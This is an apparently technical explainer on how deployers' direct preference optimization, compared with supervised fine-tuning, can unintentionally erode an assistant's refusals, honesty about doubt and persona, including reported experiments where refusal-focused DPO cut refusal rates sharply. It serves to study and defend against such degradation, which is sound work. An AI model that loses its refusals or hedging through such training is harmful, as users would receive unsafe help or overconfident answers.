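# Direct preference optimization by deployers and its effect on refusals and honesty

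## What deployers train on and what they may lose

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where one answer in each pair is labeled "better". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI developers were then using to turn raw text predictors into assistants. Deployers, companies that build no models themselves, have since begun using DPO to train a finished assistant further so that it suits one product, such as a bank's help desk or a shop's chat window.

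A developer typically trains an assistant in several stages before a deployer gets it. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, then to imitate sample answers, and then to give answers more like those that humans or AIs have judged better. The later stages produce most of the behaviour that users associate with the assistant, such as refusing to help with a burglary, admitting when it isn't sure, and keeping much the same character from one conversation to the next.

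The deployer usually wants to keep all of this and change something small. But the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both the tone of an answer and the decision to refuse, so training that changes one can also change the other. Even LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices, can change the model's answers on any topic. The deployer may therefore lose behaviour that nobody meant to change. The loss may be larger or smaller than with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simpler method, which trains the model to reproduce given answers.

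### What the pairs look like

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The three pairs below are invented, and each illustrates a different common aim.

| Aim | Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer needless refusals | How do I kill a frozen Python process? | Look up its process ID with `ps`, then run `kill` followed by that number. | I'm sorry, but I can't help with killing. |
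| Brevity | How long does it take to walk five kilometres? | About an hour. | Most adults need about an hour. Hills or a heavy bag can add a good deal to that, and I don't know your route, so take it as a rough guess. |
| Brand voice | Do you deliver on Sundays? | We sure do! Order by Friday and your boots will be there for Sunday's hike. | Yes. If you order by Friday, your order arrives on Sunday. |

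A human reader can easily see what each pair is meant to teach, but the training procedure receives only two strings of text and a label, so the model can learn any difference between the strings. In the walking pair, the preferred answer is shorter and, unlike the rejected one, expresses no doubt.

This kind of accident is easy to make. In a blog post introducing DPO to its cloud customers, Microsoft (2026) illustrates the data format with a question about the capital of France. The preferred answer states that it is Paris, and the rejected answer reads "I think it's London." The rejected answer is wrong, but it is also the only one that expresses uncertainty, so a data set full of such pairs would penalize the words "I think" as well as wrong answers. The example shows how a pair that looks careful can also teach an unintended lesson, though one sample pair in a tutorial is not evidence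 about what real deployers' data contain.

The cloud companies advertise DPO for ordinary aims like those in the table. OpenAI's developer guide, *Direct preference optimization*, recommends it for summaries that focus on the right things and for chat messages with the right tone and style. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) manual for tuning Amazon's Nova models, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, lists brand voice and communication guidelines among the reasons to use it. Microsoft's training exercise, *DPO Fine-Tuning the Adventure Works Trail Guide*, has the learner fix the tone of an assistant that recommends hiking trails. The exercise scores the model on a "tone pass rate" before training begins.

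Safety appears on these lists too. AWS suggests DPO for reducing harmful outputs, and Microsoft lists "Safety & Harmfulness Reduction" as one of the best uses. DPO can strengthen or weaken refusals, depending on the preference pairs. But a deployer that wants a friendlier tone has no reason to include harmful requests in its data.

The data sets are not large either. AWS recommends at least 1,000 pairs. For fine-tuning in general, Microsoft suggests 50 to 100 good examples for a first test and 500 or more for a model in production.

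### The two loss functions

Both methods minimize a loss, a number that is high when the model's probabilities fit the training data poorly. Training computes the loss on a batch of examples, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats.

For SFT the loss is the negative log-probability of the given answer, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely available open-source training library, describes as cross-entropy computed token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Applied to the preferred answers of a set of pairs, it reads:

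$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta\big(y_{w,t}\mid x,\, y_{w,<t}\big)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities the model assigns with them. $\mathcal{D}$ is the data set, $x$ is a prompt, and $y_w$ is the preferred answer, with $w$ for "winner". That answer has $T$ tokens; $y_{w,t}$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{w,<t}$ is everything before it. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the data. The sum inside the brackets equals $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, the log-probability of the whole answer. Lowering the loss therefore means making the preferred answer more probable, and the loss does not include the rejected answer.

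The DPO loss takes more explaining, because it comes out of a derivation. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of RLHF, which is to find a model that earns a high reward $r(x,y)$ for its answers without straying far from a starting model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

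The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. In RLHF, the reward comes from a separate model that developers must first train on human comparisons.

This problem has a known exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But one can turn the solution around and express the reward in terms of the best model, here $\pi^*$:

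$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons. It puts the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two rewards matters, both answers belong to the same prompt, and so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains no reward model at all. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training and asking for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable gives the DPO loss:

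$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_l$ is the rejected answer ($l$ for "loser"), and $\Delta_\theta$ is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of an answer under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. This equals the difference between the two log-probabilities:

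$$\Delta_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred answer is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as probable as under the reference model and the rejected answer is $e^{-3}$ (about one twentieth) times as probable. The two logarithms are 2 and −3, their difference is 5, and the loss has dropped to $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47. Any other pair of logarithms with a difference of 5 would give the same loss, which explains much of why DPO and SFT behave differently.

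A deployer's reference model is normally the assistant as it arrived, including its refusals. This protects the refusals in part, but less than the RLHF objective suggests. The reference model enters the DPO loss only through the probabilities of the two answers in each pair, so if no pair contains a request for a phishing email, for example, no term in the loss concerns how the model responds to one. The same is true of SFT, whose loss doesn't include a reference model at all. With either method, whether the model still refuses such requests is a side effect of training on other examples.

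A fair comparison between the methods needs equivalent data, which means SFT on the preferred answers from the same pairs used for DPO. Providers' instructions make this comparison natural but also complicate it, because they recommend SFT on the preferred answers before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the answers in the pairs come from the reference model; where that model is unavailable, they first make one by training on the preferred answers. OpenAI advises customers to run SFT on some or all of the preferred answers before DPO. In *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, Google Cloud strongly recommends building an SFT data set from the prompts and accepted answers in the preference data, training on it for one or two passes, and continuing with preference tuning from there.

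A deployer that follows this advice uses both SFT and DPO, which also changes the reference model. In the open-source trainer that Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documents, the reference model defaults to the model as it was just before DPO started. After a first round of SFT, that is no longer the assistant the developer shipped. If SFT removed some of the assistant's refusals, DPO then keeps the model close to a version that already lacks them. A study of the whole sequence therefore has to test the model on arrival, after SFT and after DPO to tell which stage caused the harm. Even then, it doesn't show what DPO alone would have done to the original assistant.

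### Three traits and their measures

Refusal is the easiest trait to measure. Testers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests before and after training and count the share it refuses each time. The drop is the refusal loss. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on this test, so testers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests the model refuses. The most useful harmless requests are those that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

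Suppose an assistant refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and 20 of 100 harmless ones. After training on pairs that discourage needless refusals, it refuses 94 and 3, which is what the deployer wanted. If it had instead refused 70 and 3, over-refusal would have fallen by the same amount, but refusals of harmful prompts would have fallen by 25 percentage points, and a deployer that tested only harmless prompts wouldn't have noticed. The count also depends on who or what decides that an answer is a refusal. Searching for phrases such as "I can't" takes little compute, but it can miscount answers that apologize and then comply. A second language model acting as judge catches more of these cases but also makes mistakes.

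Honesty about doubt takes two measures. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which testers sort $N$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Bin $b$ contains $n_b$ answers, $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence, and $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share that are correct. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, the gap in that bin is 0.20. Perfect calibration gives an ECE of zero. The confidence can be the probability the model assigns to a multiple-choice option or a percentage it states when asked, and the two may differ.

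Most users see neither of these, but they do see hedging, the words that express doubt or limits. More hedging isn't necessarily better, because a disclaimer on every answer carries no information. Calibrated hedging appears when the model is likely to be wrong, so it can be assessed by comparing how often wrong and right answers are hedged. Training for brevity could remove the hedges without changing the ECE, leaving the uncertainty in the model's probabilities but not in its text.

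Persona, the assistant's stable identity, values and manner across conversations, is the hardest of the three to measure, and it has no single metric comparable to the refusal rate. Testers can ask a model the same questions about its identity and values in many wordings and check whether the answers agree. They can also have a judge score transcripts for traits such as flattery or candour, or pressure the model through a long conversation to see whether its persona changes. Training for brand voice makes testing harder because the deployer wants part of the persona to change. A shop may want its assistant to sound breezier, but if the assistant also stops admitting that it is an AI, or stops telling customers that a boot is wrong for their trip, the training has changed its values as well as its manner. A persona test therefore has to score the two separately.

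### Who offers preference tuning now

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform, which includes the best-known hosted DPO service. On May 7, 2026, it stopped admitting organizations that had never used the platform, and on July 2 it shut out those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. As of November 2026, the remaining customers can create new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Their tuned models will work only as long as the base model does, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is until January 14, 2027. The DPO service already excluded the company's newer models. In June 2026, OpenAI listed it as available only for the three sizes of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

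Microsoft sells access to the same models through its Foundry platform and keeps them available longer. Foundry's classic portal offers DPO for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, though Microsoft tells most customers to start with SFT. According to the retirement schedule Microsoft had posted by June 2026, training on GPT-4.1 closes to new customers on October 14, 2026. Existing customers can continue training until at least April 14, 2027, and can run their trained models until October 14, 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts down its own copies.

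Google and Amazon show no sign of a similar retreat. Google Cloud accepts up to ten million text examples for preference tuning of Gemini models, and trains a small adapter (added weights, as in LoRA). *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, announces the feature for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite and identifies the method as DPO. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, supports DPO for Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, either with LoRA or on all the weights, and considers LoRA sufficient for most purposes. AWS also runs DPO on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The worked example in *DPO*, a page of its SageMaker manual current in November 2026, uses Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

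A deployer can also train a model without a provider. Hugging Face's trainer is free, takes pairs in much the same format as the commercial services, supports LoRA, and can train a small open-weight model such as Qwen3 0.6B with a few lines of code. Weights on a deployer's own machines have no shutdown date. The tuned model also doesn't go through the kind of screening that OpenAI applies before it allows deployment, so the deployer decides what testing the model gets.

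## How a DPO update moves probability, compared with supervised tuning

Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. DPO's gradient is the SFT gradient for the preferred answer plus a term for the rejected answer, with both multiplied by a variable factor. These additions allow the DPO loss to fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely, which cannot happen with the SFT loss.

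### The two gradients

Take a single pair and write $m$ for the margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss:

$$m = \beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they vanish when one differentiates $m$ with respect to the weights. The chain rule then gives

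$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

For SFT on the same preferred answer, the gradient is simply

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Training moves against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign in front of each expression. Supervised tuning and DPO therefore both push up the probability of the preferred answer. DPO also pushes down the probability of the rejected answer, and it multiplies both pushes by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

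The factor $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5, because $m$ is zero while the trained model still equals the reference. It falls toward 0 as the model separates the pair more clearly, and rises toward 1 if the model ranks the pair worse than the reference did. Ren and Sutherland (2024) note in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that pairs the model already separates well therefore contribute less and less to training. The factor shrinks gradually, with no jump when the preferred answer becomes more probable than the rejected one, because $m$ measures change from the reference model and not the ranking itself. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor drops to 0.1 only once the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has grown by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. Small changes per token can add up to this, because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens. If both answers are 100 tokens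 long, it is enough to raise each token's probability by about 11% in the preferred answer and lower it by about 11% in the rejected one.

At the start of training, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is only 0.05. Developers choose the learning rate (the size of each step) separately for each method, so this small value doesn't mean that DPO changes the model less than supervised tuning does.

SFT lowers the rejected answer too, since probabilities must add up to one and any gain for the preferred answer comes at the expense of others. The two methods spread that cost differently. Suppose that the model chooses among a handful of complete answers. Each has a raw score, or logit, which the softmax function turns into a probability, and training can adjust every score independently. Differentiating the losses with respect to these scores gives the following changes for one step, up to the learning rate:

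| Answer | SFT step | DPO step |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | score rises by $1-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ | score rises by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ |
| Rejected | score falls by $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ | score falls by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ |
| Any other answer $y$ | score falls by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | score stays the same |

SFT lowers an answer's score in proportion to the answer's current probability, so it barely changes the score of a rejected answer with a probability of 0.001. DPO lowers that score by as much as it raises the preferred answer's score.

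### A worked example with three replies

In a simplified example, a model can give only three replies to a harmless question that sounds dangerous: an answer, a refusal or a hedged partial reply. The deployer's pair marks the answer as preferred and the refusal as rejected, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table gives the reference model's probabilities and two possible results of training.

| | Answer | Refusal | Hedged partial reply | DPO loss | SFT loss |
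|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 1.609 |
| Result A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.591 | 0.693 |
| Result B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.531 | 2.303 |

In result A, the answer is 2.5 times as likely as before and the refusal about 0.29 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.916 and −1.253. Their difference is 2.169, which gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(0.217)$, or 0.591. In result B, the answer is half as likely as before (a log ratio of −0.693), but the refusal has almost disappeared (−4.248). The difference is 3.555, which gives a loss of 0.531. Result B therefore has the lower DPO loss, even though the deployer wanted more answers and got half as many. The SFT loss depends only on the answer's probability, so it is lower for result A.

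The logarithm in the DPO loss explains much of this. Halving the refusal's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling the answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.40, though the first change moves only 0.01 of probability and the second moves 0.20. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues more generally that the logarithm amplifies the effect of the rejected answer, and that driving that answer's probability to zero minimizes the loss whatever happens to the preferred one. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example with three possible outputs. The preferred output falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the rejected one from 0.2 to zero, so the loss reaches its minimum with 80% of the probability on the third output, which was in no preference pair.

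A low loss at result B doesn't mean that training will end up there. If training could adjust the three scores independently, it wouldn't: the answer's score would rise, the refusal's would fall, the hedged reply's would stay where it was, and the answer would gain probability at every step. A real model has no separate score for each reply, since the same weights produce all of them. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. A small step with learning rate $\eta$ on this pair then changes the preferred answer's log-probability by approximately

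$$\text{SFT: } \;\eta\,\|g_w\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \;\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

The SFT expression can't be negative, but the DPO expression is negative whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This happens when the weight changes that would raise the preferred answer's log-probability would raise the rejected answer's even more. It could easily happen with two polite replies that contain the same facts, because making the rejected reply less likely would also make the preferred one less likely.

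### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers in the data set. Several groups had already noticed the effect, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers on it.

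Yin and colleagues directly compared SFT and DPO on equivalent data, training small coding models (0.5 to 1.5 billion weights) with each method. The data came from 2,500 pairs of computer programs in which the preferred program was either correct or more efficient. SFT raised the probability of the preferred programs throughout. DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected programs, even after a first round of SFT.

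When the preferred answer loses probability, other answers gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In Yin and colleagues' efficiency task, the probability might even go to a better answer outside the pair, because the preferred program is rarely the fastest possible one.

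Catastrophic displacement can occur even in a simple setting. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask the model whether it agrees with a statement, with a one-token reply. They ran one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, then trained with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table shows four of the combinations they report, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token, before training and at its lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
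|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes (other spellings) |

In the first three rows, the preferred and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing, and tokens with the opposite meaning gain probability. In the last row, the two tokens have opposite meanings, and the lost probability goes harmlessly to other ways of writing "yes". Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or the initial SFT stage. A single prompt with one-token replies rules out interference between examples, and Razin and colleagues found similar results in models that had skipped the SFT stage.

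Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and each token has its own list, called its unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two lists. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two unembeddings have in common cancels out.

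A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each token is represented by one number that measures agreement, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden embedding by $(-1)-(-2) = +1$, toward agreement. This raises the score of Yes by 1 and lowers the scores of No by 1 and Never by 2. If the model started with probabilities of 0.85 for No, 0.10 for Yes and 0.05 for Never, it now has 0.53, 0.46 and 0.01. The loss has improved because No is now about 46 times as likely as Never, up from 17 times, but the model has also become far more likely to say yes. Real training also adjusts the token numbers, which this example holds fixed, and that pushes No back up to some extent.

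For answers of many tokens, the same analysis leads to a measure of how alike two answers are from the model's point of view, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H(y)$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of answer $y$. Then

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l) = \big\langle H(y_w),\,H(y_l)\big\rangle - \big\|H(y_w)\big\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the DPO step above, with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a fall in the preferred answer's probability. Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two collections of general preference data, by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the further the probability of its preferred answers fell in every model, while preferred answers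 in the low-scoring groups became more likely. An earlier paper had proposed counting the edits that turn one answer into the other, which takes less computation, but this count didn't usefully predict the changes, so a deployer can't spot the risky pairs by looking for similar wording.

The high-scoring pairs did share one visible trait: the rejected answer was often the longer one. Pairs that teach brevity have exactly this shape.

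### Refusal training that weakened refusals

In the best-known experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests more reliably. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench test set, had each model write two replies to every prompt, and used a judge model to label each reply as a refusal or not. They always marked a refusal as preferred over a reply that complied. When both replies were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its prompts and kept the rest for testing.

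Both assistants already refused most of these requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both the preferred and the rejected reply were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. No pair rewarded compliance over refusal or aimed at helpfulness on harmless questions. As with No and Never, pushing one refusal down also lowered the other, which left more probability for replies that complied.

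Razin and colleagues trained on each type of pair separately. Refusals dropped about as far with the two-refusal pairs alone as with the full data, so the drop did not require the minority of pairs with two compliant replies, in which the preferred reply was harmful.

Their remedy was to discard pairs whose two replies are too similar in the model's internal representations. Because long answers distort the CHES score, they used a version that corrects for length. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, which mostly contrast a refusal with a compliant reply. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, though refusals rose less than with filtering. DPO on a different set of pairs, with replies from various models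 and human labels, caused no displacement.

A deployer shouldn't read this striking result as a forecast. The 2024 study used models with 2 and 8 billion weights, and every training prompt was a harmful request, whereas a deployer's pairs would normally contain few or no such requests. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always catastrophic, and they note that DPO has often improved general assistants. They trained only with forms of DPO, so they didn't measure the effect of SFT on the same preferred refusals. SFT would be unlikely to cause a drop of this kind, because lowering its loss requires making those refusals more probable.

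Later papers accept the phenomenon but dispute its cause and how to fix it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to the missing normalization in the reward that DPO implies, which leaves answers outside the pairs unaccounted for. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single step on one isolated pair makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and that problems start when a larger data set contains answers related in meaning. The condition $g_w\cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$ allows for both this result and Razin and colleagues' experiments with a single prompt, which seem to contradict it. A single pair can produce either outcome depending on how much its two answers overlap, and related pairs add further overlap.

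Discarding 95% of a data set to counter displacement is a serious drawback for a deployer with 1,000 pairs, who would have only 50 left. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against filtering out difficult pairs, and reports better alignment scores for its own method, MixDPO, than for two loss functions with added terms to counter displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that an ambiguous pair can carry useful information even if the DPO loss handles it badly. But the MixDPO comparison uses general preference data, so it doesn't overturn the finding that filtering protected refusals.

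### Where the lost probability collects

Ren and Sutherland approached the same puzzle from a different side. They asked how a training step on one example, $u$, changes the model's predictions on another example, $o$, and split the effect into three factors:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid o) \;\approx\; -\,\eta\;\mathcal{A}(o)\;\mathcal{K}(o,u)\;\mathcal{G}(u)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the push the loss applies at the training example. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how closely the model's weights tie the two examples together, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for probabilities adding up to one. For a deployer, $u$ might be a question about delivery times and $o$ a request for a phishing email. Training on $u$ changes the reply to $o$ to the extent that $\mathcal{K}$ isn't zero.

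To observe these factors in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained small models (0.4 to 2.8 billion weights) on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or from a preference set published by Anthropic. During training, they measured the log-probabilities of many replies to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases of both answers, answers to other questions and strings of random words. Under SFT, the probability of the preferred answer rose steadily. Similar replies became more likely for a while and then less likely, even though the SFT gradient contains no explicit downward push. The probability of preferred answers to other questions in the training set also kept rising. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this might explain some hallucinations, since the model becomes more likely to answer one question with material from another.

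During DPO, all of these replies became less likely. The preferred answer fell more slowly than its paraphrases, and the rejected answer fell faster than its paraphrases, so the gap between the two answers widened as intended. The lost probability went to the tokens that were already most likely. Ren and Sutherland fed the model the preferred answer word by word and recorded the probability of the most likely token at each step. The average log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. SFT, over its whole run, had raised the preferred answers only from −130 to −90.

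They call this the squeezing effect and derive it from the downward push alone. When training lowers the probability of one option, it raises the score of every other option in proportion to that option's current probability, so the most likely option gains most. Suppose a model gives three continuations probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and training pushes down only the third, with a learning rate of 1. The new probabilities are about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The second continuation loses two fifths of its probability although nothing pushed it down directly. In the worked example, where the reference model gives the refusal a probability of 0.70, the same push on the refusal lowers it to 0.59, and both other replies gain, the answer reaching 0.28 and the hedged reply 0.13. Squeezing is worst when the rejected answer was already improbable and another answer was much more likely than the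 rest.

In DPO, the upward push on the preferred answer offsets some of this. At the first token where the two answers differ, the proportional parts of the two pushes cancel exactly because the model has read the same text in both cases. After that token the texts differ, so the cancellation is only partial. Ren and Sutherland prove the effect for a much simpler classifier and acknowledge that it is more complicated in a language model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplified setting and notes that several of its phenomena also appear in real fine-tuning.

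DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well. This should limit the squeezing effect, because an improbable rejected answer often belongs to such a pair. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, finds that this protection is often too weak, because the rejected answer's contribution to the gradient remains too large and noisy even as the weight shrinks.

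Providers usually advise running SFT on the preferred answers before DPO, but Ren and Sutherland found that the longer this SFT lasts, the more serious the fall in both answers' probabilities during DPO. A long first round of SFT makes the model's most likely outputs even more likely and may leave the rejected answers as unlikely as before, and these are the conditions for squeezing. Ren and Sutherland propose running the initial SFT on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable when DPO starts pushing them down. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, with ChatGPT as judge preferring its replies 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its replies 69% of the time and Claude 60%.

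Squeezing may not weaken refusals and could even strengthen them, because it raises the probability of the model's most likely replies, and an aligned assistant's most likely reply to a harmful request is normally a refusal. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, however, the most likely replies were among the rejected answers. Ren and Sutherland measured the probabilities of ordinary replies and didn't test refusals, so their results don't show whether refusals would become stronger or weaker in a deployer's model.

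### Rejected answers or offline data

DPO as deployers use it has two features that might cause unintended changes. It lowers the probability of rejected answers, and it trains on offline data, meaning answers fixed before training began. SFT shares only the second feature. If offline data cause most of the unintended changes, DPO and SFT should be about equally risky. If lowering the probability of rejected answers causes most of them, DPO should be riskier.

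Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, ran an experiment that separates the two. They were trying to explain why reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from its own attempts, causes less forgetting of earlier abilities than SFT does. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Fixed answers from elsewhere | Answers the model produces during training |
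|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | SFT | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Correct and incorrect answers | SimPO | GRPO |

GRPO is a common RL method that makes correct attempts more likely and incorrect ones less likely. 1–0 Reinforce uses only the correct attempts, which amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. SimPO is related to DPO and also compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. For each method, Shenfeld and colleagues plotted accuracy on the chemistry questions against the loss of earlier abilities.

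The two methods in each column caused similar amounts of forgetting. SimPO caused about as much as SFT, and 1–0 Reinforce about as little as GRPO. The amount of forgetting therefore depended largely on the source of the answers and little on whether incorrect ones were added.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the model from its starting point. In their experiments, forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification test and 71% in the language models. A model that learns from its own attempts can only reweight things it already does, so it stays close to the original, whereas training on answers from elsewhere can move it arbitrarily far. SFT on the answers of an RL-trained model caused no more forgetting than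 RL. In the image test, they could calculate the correct labelling closest to the original model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

In the worked example above, the same divergence from the reference model is 0.58 for result A and 2.89 for result B, yet the DPO loss is lower at B. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the RLHF objective's penalty on distance doesn't reliably carry over to DPO.

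Other work also points to offline data as a cause of forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined SFT data token by token and found many places where the model was confident of one word and the training answer contained another. Ignoring those tokens, with no other change to the method, nearly eliminated forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that SFT forgets more than RL, though its simulations show that the order can reverse if the original model concentrates on a single kind of answer. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) credits a different feature of RL. Its updates shrink when the model has little to learn from an example, while SFT pushes toward the given answer regardless. DPO's weight shrinks in a similar way. But SimPO's loss also flattens as a pair separates, and SimPO still forgot as much as SFT, so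 that feature alone doesn't seem to be enough to reduce forgetting.

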